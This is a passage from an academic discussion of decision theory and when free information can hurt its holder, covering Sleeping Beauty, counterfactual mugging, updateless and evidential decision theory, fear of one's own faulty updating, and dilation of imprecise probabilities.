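Abramowitz (2025), in *Sleeping Kelly*, objects that all these Dutch books assume Beauty should maximise her expected winnings. Someone who did that with favourable bets at even odds would stake everything each time and, if she kept playing, eventually lose it all. Beauty would do better to maximise the long-run growth of her wealth, following a rule named after the physicist John Kelly.

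Suppose Beauty can stake a fraction b of her wealth on tails at even odds at each waking. On heads, her wealth is multiplied by (1 − b). On tails, it is multiplied by (1 + b)². From Sunday's point of view, growth is greatest when she maximises

½ log(1 − b) + log(1 + b)

which gives b = 1/3. On waking, a thirder who considers the current bet maximises ⅓ log(1 − b) + ⅔ log(1 + b). This is two-thirds of the Sunday expression, so she also stakes a third of her wealth. Her best stake doesn't change when she wakes.

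Abramowitz proves that such a thirder is safe from Dutch books. The thirder accepts a Sunday bet only if the factor by which it multiplies her wealth on heads, times the factor on tails, is above 1. She accepts a waking bet only if its heads factor times the square of its tails factor is above 1. Multiplying these conditions together shows that the product of her total factors on heads and tails is above 1, so at least one result of the toss leaves her richer.

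A halfer who judges the waking bets one at a time can lose money however the coin lands. She would accept a waking bet that adds half to her wealth on heads and takes just under a third on tails, since she would be indifferent if it took exactly a third (3/2 × 2/3 = 1). She would also accept a Sunday bet that doubles her wealth on tails and takes slightly more than a third on heads. With both bets, she loses a little on heads. On tails she takes the waking bet twice, and her wealth falls to about 2 × (2/3)² = 8/9 of what it was.

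Maximising the growth of wealth instead of expected winnings does not settle the dispute between halfers and thirders. The halfer loses money because she ignores the second tails bet. If she treated her choice as covering both wakings, she would square the factor by which the bet multiplies her wealth on tails. She would then be using the same test as the thirder and be equally safe. The objection to maximising expected winnings also matters less when the stakes are small. If the bets are for cents and Beauty has thousands of dollars, she would accept nearly the same bets under either rule.

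### Good policies and bad equilibria

So far, the aim has been to find a way of choosing at each waking that agrees with the best policy. A weaker requirement is that someone already following the best policy should never have reason to abandon it. Game theorists call a policy an equilibrium if, at each point where the player chooses, she can't do better by changing her choice there while keeping to the policy elsewhere. Under EDT, changing her choice means changing it at every point she can't tell apart from the present one, while under CDT it means changing it only at the present one.

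Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, cite a result by Oesterheld and Conitzer that the best policy is always both an EDT equilibrium and a CDT equilibrium. Someone with a poor memory who follows the best policy therefore won't want to depart from it under either theory. Berker, Tewolde and colleagues also show that every EDT equilibrium is a CDT equilibrium, though not the other way round.

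These definitions measure a change by how it affects the expected payoff of the whole game, calculated before the game starts. The measure could instead be what the player expects from her present situation onwards. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) prefers the perspective from before the game for AI agents and teams, because what matters to them is an action's effect on the overall payoff. If a player conditions on being a decider and then counts every decider's choice, she isn't using the paper's measure, so the paper's result doesn't apply to her.

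There may also be equilibria other than the best policy. In Psy-Kosh's problem, if all ten people plan to say yea, none of them can increase the expected donation by changing only their own plan. Suppose instead that one forgetful person takes every decider's place and says yea with probability p. At p = 1, the average donation is $550. Lowering p to 0.99 reduces it to about $510, because the nine answers sometimes disagree. Only a large change, to p = 0, raises it to $700. She can therefore keep choosing yea under CDT, which considers one answer at a time, whereas under EDT with the prior probabilities she compares the two whole policies and chooses nay.

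Berker and colleagues show that improving someone's memory can add bad equilibria of this kind. Suppose a player chooses left or right twice. She earns 1 for going left both times, a tiny amount for going right then left, and nothing otherwise. If she can't remember her first move when she makes the second, the only equilibrium is to go left both times. If she can remember it, she might plan to start with right and then choose the opposite of her first move. Under this plan, switching to left at the start would earn her nothing, because she would then go right. And since she never does start with left, planning to go right after it never lowers her payoff.

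Such a plan is foolish, and Berker and colleagues regard the example as a defect in the definitions, since a player on her own can always ignore what she remembers. They fix this by requiring the plan to be sensible even at points she doesn't expect to reach. If she has perfect memory, only the best policy meets the stricter definitions.

Such cases matter for arguments about Beauty's probability. In *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* ("de se" means self-locating), Conitzer points out that when a belief seems to lead to bad actions, the cause may be something unrelated to the belief, such as a failure to coordinate with oneself at another awakening. Coordination doesn't matter in games where the payoffs of separate choices add up. In those games, a thirder who follows CDT always gets the best expected payoff by the prior, while a halfer who follows it sometimes doesn't.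 Psy-Kosh's payoffs don't add up in this way, because the charity gets nothing if the deciders disagree.

### Whether a bad bet discredits a belief

DiGiovanni accepts that a thirder who follows EDT will take both of Briggs's bets, but denies that this counts against her belief. If she can commit on Sunday, she sees that taking both bets guarantees a loss and commits to taking only the Sunday bet. If she can't, she wakes up and is offered a single bet. She thinks tails more likely and expects to choose the same way at both wakings, so she has good reason to accept. On this view, the combined loss doesn't show that accepting the second bet was a mistake.

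The opposing view, which DiGiovanni calls pragmatism, is that one should adopt a rule for updating only if one acts on the resulting beliefs and they lead to good decisions, and that there is no independent reason to adopt it.

An example from Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, shows the appeal of this view. A mathematical claim is as likely to be true as false until a calculator that is right 99% of the time reports that it is true. Betting on the claim at odds of 99 to 1 seems obviously right. But suppose a hundred people who care equally about one another each consult such a calculator, and those who see "true" may bet. About 99 of them see "true" if the claim is true, and about one does if it is false. Someone who conditions on seeing "true" gives the claim a probability of 99%. If she then follows EDT and counts the bets of everyone who bets alongside her, she multiplies the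 odds by 99 again and is willing to risk $9,801 to win $1. Judged before anyone consults a calculator, each person should risk at most $99 to win $1.

A pragmatist can also question the commitment meant to save Beauty. If she resolves on Sunday to act as though she will never become more confident of tails, it is unclear what purpose her later confidence serves. And if she would ignore that confidence whenever she could plan ahead, she should arguably ignore it when she can't. DiGiovanni replies that EDT ranks only the acts still available, so Beauty uses her belief whenever she still has a choice to make, which she doesn't once she has committed herself.

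He also thinks pragmatism makes Beauty's beliefs about the coin depend on things that have no bearing on how it landed. She would have to be a halfer if she accepted EDT and a thirder if she accepted CDT, and if she were undecided between the theories, her probability for heads would have to reflect that. It would also depend on whether she cares about other people, since the calculator argument doesn't apply to someone who cares only about her own winnings.

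Refusing to update can also lead to bad bets. In one of DiGiovanni's examples, ten people each receive a red jacket if a coin lands tails, and one of them at random receives one if it lands heads. Everyone in a red jacket can accept a deal that pays $1 + C on heads and costs $1 on tails. Judged before the coin toss, accepting is worthwhile only if C is more than 9, because a person is ten times as likely to get the offer on tails. Someone who doesn't count her jacket as evidence still gives heads a probability of 1/2. If she also cares only about her own money, or doubts that the others will choose as she does, she may accept when C is far too small, because the other people then affect neither her probabilities nor the payoffs she considers.

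Psy-Kosh's problem is harder for a pragmatist than Sleeping Beauty is. Alice needs a probability of 0.9 to see that the private $80 ticket is worth buying, and she may have to decide about the ticket and the charity in the same minute. A pragmatist could tell her to use 0.9 for the ticket and 1/2 for the charity. But the 1/2 comes from dividing each state's probability by its number of deciders, which gives the two states equal weight (0.9/9 = 0.1/1). It describes how much her vote should count in each state, not how confident she is that the coin landed tails. The original Sleeping Beauty problem has no such ticket. All of Beauty's winnings are pooled, and a thirder who follows CDT accepts exactly the same repeated bets as a halfer who follows EDT.

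## When others respond to how you would use the information

Information can also hurt its holder when somebody else knows about it and changes their behaviour. This differs from Psy-Kosh's problem, where nobody reacts to what the deciders learn and they do badly only because they all use it in the same way.

*Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) gives the example of two firms that make the same product at the same cost. For illustration, suppose production costs nothing and the price in dollars is 12 minus the total number of units. If the firms choose their output at the same time, each makes 4 units, sells them at $4 and earns $16. Suppose instead that the second firm sees the first firm's output before choosing its own. If the first firm makes 6 units, the second firm's best response is to make only 3. The price falls to $3, so the first firm earns $18 and the second,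 better informed firm earns $9.

If the second firm could bind itself to make 4 units whatever it saw, the first firm would do best to make 4 as well, and both would earn $16 again. But an unenforceable promise to make 4 isn't credible, because once the first firm has made 6, the second earns $9 by making 3 and only $8 by making 4.

### An informed player who does worse

In an example from Martin Osborne's game theory textbook, the information is about the state of the world rather than the opponent's move. SIPTA's *Conditional Probabilities and the value of information* (2022), a set of lecture slides from a society that studies imprecise probability, works through the example. Ruth chooses Top or Bottom and Carl chooses Left, Middle or Right, without seeing each other's choice. The world is in one of two equally likely states. Some payoffs depend on a small number that Osborne leaves unspecified,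 which is 0.1 in the table. Ruth's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0.3 |
| State 1, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 3 |
| State 2, Top | 1, 0.2 | 1, 0.3 | 1, 0 |
| State 2, Bottom | 2, 2 | 0, 3 | 0, 0 |

Suppose neither player knows the state. If Ruth plays Bottom, Left is worth 2 to Carl, while Middle and Right average 1.5 each. If she plays Top, Left is worth 0.2 and the others average 0.15 each. So Carl plays Left whatever he expects Ruth to do. Ruth can work this out, so she plays Bottom, and each gets 2.

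Now suppose Carl learns the state and Ruth knows he has. Whatever she does, his best choice is Right in state 1 and Middle in state 2, so she expects him never to play Left. Against Middle or Right, Top earns her 1 and Bottom earns her nothing, so she plays Top, and Carl gets 0.3. Telling Ruth the state as well wouldn't help, since Carl would still have no reason to play Left.

Carl is worse off with the information only because Ruth switches to Top. If her choice stayed the same, the information would raise his payoff by half, from 2 to 3 against Bottom and from 0.2 to 0.3 against Top. If he learned the state in secret, he would get 3, because Ruth would still choose Bottom.

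Wheeler's *Less Is More for Bayesians, Too* quotes Osborne's explanation that someone deciding alone can always ignore what she has learned, whereas a player may be worse off if the others know she is better informed. Carl can ignore the state too, but he can't convince Ruth that he will. If he could show her that he had handed his move to a machine that always plays Left, she would play Bottom and they would each get 2 again. A promise to play Left isn't enough, because if she believed it, he could get 3 by breaking it.

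Wheeler compares the game to the economist George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Buyers know that the dealer can tell a good car from a bad one, so they won't pay a good car's price for any of his cars, and both sides miss sales that would have suited them. Dealers now get around this by sharing their knowledge with buyers through certificates and warranties. Wheeler points out that making dealers as ignorant as their customers would also solve the problem.

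None of this contradicts Good's theorem, which assumes that getting information doesn't change the probabilities of the states. From Carl's point of view, Ruth's move is part of the state of the world, and his becoming informed changes it from Bottom to Top. SIPTA adds that the same thing can happen without a second player. Suppose you can bet on or against a claim, and a correct bet pays 1. The claim has a probability of 0.75, but making a certain observation would lower that to 0.6, and the result would tell you nothing about the claim. You should decline the observation even though it is free, because making it would lower the value of your best bet from 0.75 to 0.6.

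### Counterfactual mugging

In counterfactual mugging, a reliable predictor responds to how you would use a piece of information, but only if you never receive it. She tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she tells you so and asks you for $1. If it lands tails, she pays you $5 only if she predicts that you would have paid her on heads. You know all this, and she has just told you that the coin landed heads.

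Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $5 − ½ × $1 = $2, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. After you learn that the coin landed heads, paying is worth −$1 and refusing is still worth nothing.

The case comes from *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov 2009). The predictor asks for $100 and the possible reward is $10,000, so paying has an expected value of $4,950 before the coin lands. Nesov specifies that you hear about the arrangement only after the coin has landed, so you cannot commit in advance, and that you will never meet the predictor again. According to a comment under his post, the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had reported a similar case in 2007. A traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god each day, and the god rewards only travellers who would have given money to the beggar.

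Information about the result has negative value if you will do what is best for you once you have it. Suppose that before the toss you could sign a form authorising the predictor to take $1 on heads. You would sign, because you would expect to gain $2. If you instead had to choose after seeing the result, you would refuse to pay on heads, and the predictor would foresee this and pay you nothing on tails. Before the toss, it would therefore be worth paying up to $2 to decide without seeing the coin.

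The theorem fails here because the payoff after one observation depends on what you would do after another. The $5 for tails depends on what you would choose after heads, just as the bonus in the example with A and B depended on what the agent would have chosen after the other test result. You are right to be certain that the coin landed heads, so your beliefs aren't at fault.

### Counterfactual mugging as a limiting case

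One argument for paying is that counterfactual mugging is just an extreme version of Psy-Kosh's problem, in which most people agree that the deciders should say nay. Saying nay rather than yea costs the charity $300 if there are nine deciders and gains it $600 if there is one. Like someone who pays the predictor, a decider who says nay gives something up in the state that her evidence favours in exchange for a larger gain in the other state.

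To make the comparison exact, suppose first that the predictor predicts what you would do on heads by running a simulation of you that believes the coin landed heads. On tails, the simulation's choice determines whether you get the $5. The predictor is then making a single offer, in which you lose $1 on heads and gain $5 on tails, and the same way of deciding determines whether you accept it however the coin lands.

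In the next variation, you might not get to choose at all. You are asked with probability 0.9 on heads and 0.1 on tails, but your decision applies even if you aren't asked. We can specify how this works by replacing the one person with ten identical copies who share a bank account. On heads, nine of them receive a green marble, and on tails only one does. Everyone with a marble decides whether to accept the offer, and they all decide alike because they are identical. The predictor makes a single payment to or from the shared account. This is Psy-Kosh's problem, except that the amounts are different and the deciders are copies.

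The table shows what happens as the share of copies who get a marble approaches 100% on heads and 0% on tails. The third column gives the value of accepting for a copy who conditions on having a marble and counts the whole payment.

| Copies asked on heads and tails | Probability of heads for a copy with a marble | Value of accepting for that copy | Value of the policy beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
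| 90% and 10% | 0.9 | −$0.40 | +$2 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.99 | −$0.94 | +$2 |
| 100% and 0% | 1 | −$1 | +$2 |

The last row has the same values as counterfactual mugging. The policy is worth $2 in all three rows, so if accepting is right in the first two, it would seem strange for it to become wrong in the third.

Benya Fallenstein argued for the same connection earlier in *SUDT a toy decision theory for updateless anthropics*. In her simple updateless decision theory, you describe a problem by listing the possible worlds with their prior probabilities, the situations in which you might have to choose, and the acts available in each. Each combination of a world and a policy has an outcome, and you should follow the policy whose outcomes have the highest expected utility under the prior.

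In Fallenstein's version of counterfactual mugging, a coin that had only a one in a thousand chance of landing heads has landed heads. The predictor asks you to choose H or T. If you choose H, humanity will flourish, and if you choose T, the predictor will destroy it. Had the coin landed tails, the predictor would have let humanity flourish only if it had predicted that you would choose T on heads. The policy of choosing H saves humanity with probability 1/1000, and the policy of choosing T saves it with probability 999/1000. Fallenstein's theory therefore recommends T, even though you know the coin landed heads and choosing T will destroy humanity.

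She then replaces you with a million people. On heads, the predictor asks all of them, and on tails, only one, chosen at random. Humanity flourishes if everyone asked picks the letter that matches the coin. Heads was a thousand times less likely than tails beforehand, but each person is a million times more likely to be asked on heads, so anyone who is asked should be about 99.9% sure of heads. If everyone therefore chooses H, humanity survives with probability 1/1000, but if everyone plans to choose T, it survives with probability 999/1000, as in the one-person case. Fallenstein calls this problem the "probably counterfactual mugging", because being asked makes tails very improbable without ruling it out.

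Both arguments leave out a difference between the finite cases and the limit. With ten copies, or a million people, somebody always makes the choice on tails, so the payment can be divided among the deciders. With ten copies, accepting is worth 0.9 × −1/9 + 0.1 × 5 = $0.40 to each copy with a marble, so she accepts. In the limit, nobody has a marble on tails, and the same calculation would require dividing $5 by zero people. The payment then depends on what the predictor thinks you would have done in a situation that never arose.

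So one can consistently say nay in Psy-Kosh's problem and refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. Alice still thinks there is a 10% chance that she is the only decider, in which case nay gains the charity $600, whereas someone the predictor has told about heads knows that she won't receive the $5 whatever she does. Fallenstein's description treats the two problems alike because it omits whether anyone is actually asked in a given world. She admits that it hides why anyone would disagree.

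### Whether to pay

The case for refusing is that you know the coin landed heads, so paying costs you $1 and gains you nothing. You never promised the predictor anything, and she rewards people for a commitment you had no opportunity to make. The usual argument for paying is that people who pay do better on average. One can object that this is circular, because the average includes the tails branch, and whether that branch should still count is the point in dispute.

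The most common reply starts from the idea that if you had known about the arrangement in advance, you would have bound yourself to pay, for instance by signing a contract that fines you $1,000 if you refuse. A comment under Nesov's post argues that you should likewise want to be the sort of person who pays, since such people have an even chance of the reward, and that being such a person means paying when the time comes.

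This shows that it was good to be disposed to pay, but it isn't clear that paying now is therefore rational. A selfish person who expects to meet more predictors could keep the dollar today and resolve to pay from tomorrow on. The value of the disposition also depends on which predictors you are likely to meet. Suppose that with probability p you will instead meet someone who gives $5 to people who would have refused in counterfactual mugging. Being disposed to pay is then worth 2(1 − p) and being disposed to refuse is worth 5p, so being disposed to pay is better only if p is below 2/7.

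Another comment gives a more familiar case. A lottery has two $100 tickets left, and one of them wins $10,000. Its organisers come to your house while you are out, and your friend Bob buys a ticket for you with his own money. It loses, and he asks for his $100. Most people would feel they owed it to him. But Bob spent money on your behalf, and you have a friendship to keep up, while the predictor has spent nothing and will never see you again.

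Fallenstein gives an example that separates the value of commitment from the value of paying. The predictor tells you that she tossed her coin a million years ago, and that if it had landed the other way, she would have turned the sky green. Everyone who has ever lived has seen a blue sky, so nobody has ever had a selfish reason to commit to paying. Fallenstein used to think that you should therefore refuse, but she changed her mind because she came to think that your choice can matter in a world where you don't exist.

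To explain how, she compares a person's reasoning to a computer program. A program has a definite output whether or not anyone runs it, and a predictor who can work out the output can act on it. If the sky were green, you would never have existed, but the predictor could still pay or withhold money according to what you would have done. Fallenstein calls a possible conscious experience that nobody has a "logical zombie". If such a possible person reasoned "I am conscious, so I exist, so I can ignore the other branch", the reasoning would be the same as yours, and people in the real world could be worse off as a result. This explains how a payment can depend on a choice nobody makes, but it doesn't give someone who sees a blue sky a reason to care about payments under a green one.

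The simulation reply tries to give a reason to pay that doesn't involve caring about unreal branches. If the predictor makes her prediction by simulating you on heads, then when you hear that the coin landed heads, you can't be sure it did, because you would hear the same thing if you were the simulation. You may be choosing on behalf of a real person who stands to gain $5. If you care about that person as much as yourself, and think the two possibilities equally likely, paying is worth $2.

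But this reply changes the case by adding a decider on tails, so you are no longer certain of heads. If the predictor relies on your friends' reports, or on a proof about how you reason, the reply gives you no reason to pay. It can also lead to bad decisions if you count simulations carelessly. Suppose the predictor asks for $101 on heads, pays only $100 on tails, and runs two simulations. Someone who thinks she is equally likely to be the real person or either simulation, and credits herself with the whole payment, values paying at 1/3 × −101 + 2/3 × 100 = $33. Before the coin is tossed, the policy of paying is worth −$0.50. The values differ because she counts the $100 twice, just as Psy-Kosh's deciders each count the whole donation.

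You can also care directly, to varying degrees, about how things go in the branch that didn't happen. If you give tails outcomes a fraction w of the weight you give to actual ones, you should pay whenever 5w is more than 1, so a weight of a quarter is enough. Someone who gives them no weight refuses, and it is hard to find any inconsistency in that preference.

In a symmetrical version of the problem, the predictor asks you for $1 whichever way the coin lands, then pays you $5 if you would have paid had it landed the other way. Someone who pays in both cases always gains $4, while someone who refuses in both gains nothing. Refusing out of indifference to the other branch therefore leaves a person with less money for certain. But someone who cares only about the actual branch has a reason to pay here if she thinks her choices on heads and tails are correlated, because paying on heads is then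 a sign that she would have paid on tails. She can accept that reason and still refuse in the original problem, where nothing she receives on heads depends on what she would do on tails.

### Acts that determine whether you are asked

Another of Fallenstein's arguments against updating doesn't require anyone to care about unrealised branches. A predictor wakes you in the year 2100, after decades in suspended animation, and hands you a box with a button. Pressing it will hurt you badly and do nothing else. She explains that either humanity is flourishing and she predicted that you would press the button, or humanity has died out and she predicted that you wouldn't. In any other case, she would have woken you without giving you a button.

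Suppose you evaluate each act by conditioning on having the button and on performing that act. Because the predictor is rarely wrong, humanity is almost certainly flourishing if you press the button and has almost certainly died out if you don't. Pressing therefore looks far better, as though you could save everyone by hurting yourself. But your decision has no effect on whether humanity survived. Under a policy of pressing, you suffer if humanity is flourishing, whereas under a policy of not pressing, you don't suffer in either case. Not pressing is clearly the better policy, and Fallenstein's theory recommends it.

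She also tries a rule that keeps the prior probabilities but gives no weight to worlds in which nobody offers you a button. If flourishing and extinction were equally likely beforehand, this rule compares half the value of flourishing and being hurt with half the value of extinction and being unhurt, so it still favours pressing. Its answers can change if you add the same number to every utility, which shouldn't make any difference.

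Fallenstein concludes that one should give up updating as a general method of making decisions and choose policies by the prior. A narrower conclusion is that the mistake comes from treating the act as evidence about a past event it can't affect. Under CDT, you can condition on having the button and be as confident as you like that humanity is flourishing, but you hold that probability fixed when you compare pressing with not pressing. Pressing then only hurts you, so you don't press. Fallenstein would still object to CDT because a causal decision theorist refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging.

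### Paying to make bad news less informative

In 1981, David Lewis charged that EDT "commends the ostrich as rational", meaning that its followers manage the news they receive and neglect what they can change. He had Newcomb's problem in mind. In *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, Isaacs and Levinstein (2024) agree with the charge but think Newcomb's problem doesn't support it.

Philosophers still disagree about whether to take one box or two. Other theories also recommend taking only the opaque box, for reasons unrelated to news. Under functional decision theory, you consider what would follow if your decision procedure gave a different answer, including wherever the predictor relied on that procedure. Under cohesive decision theory, you do what you would have wanted to bind yourself to do at the start of your life. So taking one box isn't by itself a sign that someone is avoiding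 unwelcome facts.

Their own case needs no outside predictor. Captors toss a fair coin in private. They will release their prisoner, John, if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before he learns which, he goes through two rounds in a cell. In each round, a light flashes. It is green with probability 0.9 if the coin landed heads, and red with probability 0.9 if it landed tails. Whenever John sees red, he can pay $1 to ensure the light is red in any later round. He then forgets the round. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red, and he has just seen red.

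Paying a dollar can't help John, but an evidential decision theorist would pay. If John doesn't pay, the red light is good evidence of tails, and he gives torture a probability of 0.9. If he pays, that is evidence that he also pays any other time he sees red. So he may be in the second round, where the light is red only because he rigged it in the first. The red light is then weaker evidence of tails, so he gives torture a lower probability.

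How much lower John's probability of torture is if he pays depends on how one treats self-locating information. If he conditions only on the fact that he sees red in at least one round, the probability is about 0.84 whether he pays or not, and he no longer has a reason under EDT to pay. Isaacs and Levinstein rule out this response by adding a second coin, which determines which of the two lights is bright and which is dim, so no two of John's experiences can be the same. Suppose he sees a dim red light. If he is someone who pays, the chance of seeing one at some point is 0.945 on tails and 0.145 on heads, so his probability of torture is 0.945/1.09, or about 0.867. If he is someone who doesn't pay, his probability of torture is still 0.9. Under EDT, he should therefore pay the dollar, because doing so appears to lower the probability by about three percentage points.

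An evidential decision theorist would also pay $1 not to learn what is in Newcomb's opaque box, but Isaacs and Levinstein find this less damaging, because she is preventing a later choice she now thinks is bad. The clock-watcher in Ahmed and Salow's example likewise doesn't look, so as not to make bad bets. John, by contrast, has no later choice to make except whether to pay again.

Defenders of EDT often ask causal decision theorists why they aren't rich, since people who take one box usually leave with more money. John's case turns this argument against them. People who pay are tortured exactly as often as people who don't, and end up a dollar or two poorer. They are tortured less often per red light they see, but only because they see more red lights. Isaacs and Levinstein compare this to a company that warns people about their coming migraines and, for an extra fee, also sends them false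 warnings at random. The false warnings would make each warning less alarming without preventing any migraines.

In a well-known defence of EDT, Ellery Eells argues that an agent can notice the inclinations on which a predictor bases a prediction. Once the agent takes them into account, her act gives her no further evidence about the prediction. This doesn't help John, because what matters is whether he actually paid in the other round, and his present choice is evidence of that whatever he feels. The case also doesn't depend on memory loss, since it can instead involve twins who are sure to choose alike.

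An evidential decision theorist could still question whether EDT alone is to blame. Before the first light flashes, John gives torture a probability of 1/2 whatever he plans to do on seeing red, so even under EDT he should plan not to pay. He changes his mind only when he conditions on the red light and then treats his choice as evidence about the other round. The EDT thirder who accepts Briggs's bets departs from her Sunday plan in the same way. Isaacs and Levinstein blame EDT because conditioning on the light is uncontroversial once the brightness varies, and because a causal decision theorist can also condition on it and still keep his dollar.

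## When the updating or the probabilities cannot be relied on

Free information can also harm someone who faces no opponent, predictor or copy. The unmarked clock was an example, because the things a person might learn from a glance overlap. In other cases the observations are exact, but the person may draw the wrong conclusion from them or has no definite probabilities to update.

### Grading without names

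Many teachers mark papers without looking at the students' names, though a name takes no effort to read and can be relevant. If George got an A on his first paper, that is some evidence that his second is good too. By Good's theorem, a teacher who is certain of weighing this evidence correctly can only expect to gain by looking. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that a teacher without this certainty may be right not to look, because she may treat George's A as better evidence than it is.

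Suppose the teacher's best estimate from the paper alone is 70 marks, and the harm of a wrong mark is the square of the error. The name would tell her whether the student did well or badly last time, and she thinks the two are equally likely. On reflection, she thinks a good record should raise her estimate by 2 marks and a bad one should lower it by 2. If she makes this adjustment, looking at the name reduces the expected squared error by 4.

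But she might get carried away and adjust by 8 marks. She would then be 6 marks away from the best estimate instead of 2, and the expected squared error would be 36 − 4 = 32 higher than if she had left the mark at 70. If ε is the probability that she overreacts, the expected gain from looking is

4(1 − ε) − 32ε = 4 − 36ε

This is negative if ε is above 1/9. A teacher who thinks she would overreact one time in five should therefore keep the names covered, even if she would in fact make the right adjustment every time.

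Good's proof uses the act that is best after conditioning. Neth instead uses the act the agent expects to pick, which may be different, and values it by the agent's present probabilities. The value of information can then be negative.

Neth explains several other habits in the same way. Someone may decline a blood test because they might mistake a harmless fluctuation within the normal range for a trend and get unnecessary treatment. An investor may avoid checking share prices every day for fear of reacting to small movements. These explanations compete with others, such as a dislike of bad news. A school may also cover the names on papers because it thinks it fair for marks to depend on the paper alone, and that reason would hold even if its teachers never overreacted.

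### How much doubt is enough

If the information is irrelevant to the decision, any doubt can be a reason to refuse it. In Neth's example, someone will toss a fair coin twice, and Ann can bet on the second toss. She wins $1 if she is right and loses $2 if she is wrong, so a bet is worth making only if she is more than two-thirds sure of the result. She isn't, so she plans not to bet.

Ann can learn the result of the first toss before she decides whether to bet on the second. The result should make no difference, but she thinks there is some probability ε that she will commit the gambler's fallacy and become 90% confident that the second toss will go the other way. She would then bet, and by her present probabilities that bet loses 50 cents on average. Looking is therefore worth −ε/2 dollars, which is negative however small ε is.

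In a second version, the coin has an unknown bias, so the first toss is useful. Ann thinks that whichever side comes up first has a 2/3 chance of coming up again. This time she can make a bet that wins or loses $1, or a riskier one that wins $2 or loses $10. If she conditions correctly on the first toss, she makes the smaller bet, which is worth 33 cents. If she becomes overconfident, she makes the riskier bet, which is really worth −$2. If ε is her chance of becoming overconfident, looking is worth (1 − ε)/3 − 2ε, so she should refuse to look if ε is above 1/7. Neth has the overconfident Ann become 90% sure, but the two bets are tied at exactly 90%, so she has to be a little surer than that to prefer the riskier one.

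Neth proves that for anyone with any doubt that they will condition correctly, there is some possible decision before which they would do better to refuse free information. We can construct such a decision by finding a claim that the faulty update would make too probable, then offering a bet on it that breaks even at a probability between the right one and the wrong one. Ann's bet on the fair coin breaks even at 2/3, between the right probability of 1/2 and the wrong one of 0.9.

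The proof assumes that, given the evidence, Ann's mistakes have nothing to do with which act is best. A clairvoyant who departs from conditioning because she can foresee the second toss would do better than someone who conditions. When the assumption holds, doubt about one's updating never increases the value of information, but it often leaves that value positive. A teacher who puts the chance of overreacting at 5% should still look at the names, because the expected value of looking is 4 − 36 × 0.05 = 2.2.

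### Whether an ideal agent would have such doubts

Neth argues that these examples apply even to people who reason well. Ann may condition correctly every time and still not be certain that she always will, because whether she will is an empirical question. She might have a stroke, or someone might give her a drug that makes people prone to the gambler's fallacy. If she gave such failures a probability of zero, conditioning could never raise that probability, even if she learned that she had just taken the drug.

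Brown's result and similar arguments support conditioning as a plan, but they don't show that one should be certain of carrying it out. Neth compares this to a runner who plans to finish a ten-kilometre race but knows she may not. One can also doubt the rule itself. The philosopher Igor Douven has argued that a rule that gives extra weight to the best explanation sometimes leads to the truth faster than conditioning does. Someone who takes this seriously may be unsure which rule she will follow, even if she is sure she will be rational.

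Neth (2023), in *Non-Ideal Decision Theory*, therefore finds it unclear whether agents with such doubts are non-ideal. It depends on what "ideal" means. Ann can be a perfect reasoner, but Good's theorem is about perfect reasoners who are certain they will remain so, and she isn't certain. Neth also points out that a model of how to make AI agents always defer to people relies on free information never having negative value, so the same doubts would affect that model.

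None of this supports ignoring a fact that one has already taken into account correctly. If the teacher has seen a good record and raised her estimate to 72, she should give 72. If she has seen the record and can't tell whether her new estimate is a fair adjustment or an overreaction, keeping the mark at 70 may be safer, by the same calculation as before. In that case she still considers the record relevant but distrusts her inference from it.

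### A fair coin and a claim of unknown probability

In other cases, an agent is certain that she will update as she should, but her probabilities are imprecise. Many philosophers think a person's evidence can be too thin to support a single number. They represent her opinion by a set of probability functions, and when she learns something, she conditions every function in the set on it. This can lead to dilation, in which a precise probability becomes imprecise whatever she learns.

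Suppose someone tosses a fair coin, and p is an unrelated claim about which you know nothing, so that your probability for p covers the whole interval from 0 to 1. Take one function in your set, and let x be the probability it gives to p. Since the coin has nothing to do with p, this function divides its probability as follows:

| | p is true | p is false |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | x/2 | (1 − x)/2 |
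| Tails | x/2 | (1 − x)/2 |

Each probability function in your set gives p some probability x, and all of them give heads a probability of 1/2. A friend who knows both how the coin landed and whether p is true now tells you that it landed heads if and only if p. This leaves only "heads and p true" and "tails and p false", which have a total probability of 1/2. The first has probability x/2, so the new probability of heads is (x/2)/(1/2) = x. Since your set contains a function for every value of x in the interval, your probability for heads has spread from exactly 1/2 to the whole interval.

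If your friend had instead told you that the coin landed heads if and only if p is false, the new probability of heads would have been 1 − x, which covers the same interval. So you know before she speaks that you will lose your precise opinion about the coin, whichever she says.

Each step is ordinary conditioning, though the result seems strange. Once you know that heads and p are either both true or both false, they must have the same probability. Your friend has given you no reason to think p more or less likely than before, so the probability of heads becomes as uncertain as the probability of p. A function that started with x = 0.9 still gives p a probability of 0.9 after what your friend told you, so p does not become 50% likely just because the coin is fair.

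### Whether to pay for ignorance

Dilation matters for decisions because it can make a clearly good bet no longer look clearly good. *Can Free Evidence Be Bad?* (Bradley and Steele 2016) gives an example with two urns, X and Y. Each contains ten marbles, and you know that ten of the twenty are black and ten are white, but not how many of each colour are in either urn. Someone tosses a fair coin to choose an urn and draws a marble from it. You can accept a bet that wins 3 if the marble is black and loses 1 if it is white.

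Whatever the urns contain, the chance of black is 1/2, so the bet is worth 1. If you first learn which urn was selected by the coin toss, your probability for black widens to the whole interval from 0 to 1, because that urn might contain any number of black marbles. The bet's expected value is then anywhere between −1 and 3.

What you would do next depends on your rule for choosing. Under gamma-maximin, you choose the act whose lowest expected value is highest. After learning which urn it was, you would refuse the bet, since refusing is worth 0 and the bet might be worth −1. You can foresee this, so getting the information is worth 0 to you, while betting without it is worth 1. You would therefore pay any amount below 1 not to find out.

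Bradley and Steele compare the set of probability functions to a committee. One member, Mrs. Black, thinks all the black marbles are in urn X, and another, Mr. White, thinks they are all in urn Y. Each has precise probabilities, so by Good's theorem each would want to learn which urn it was if they could then decide alone. But the committee decides together, and both members expect it to refuse the bet whichever urn it turns out to be, so both vote to pay not to find out.

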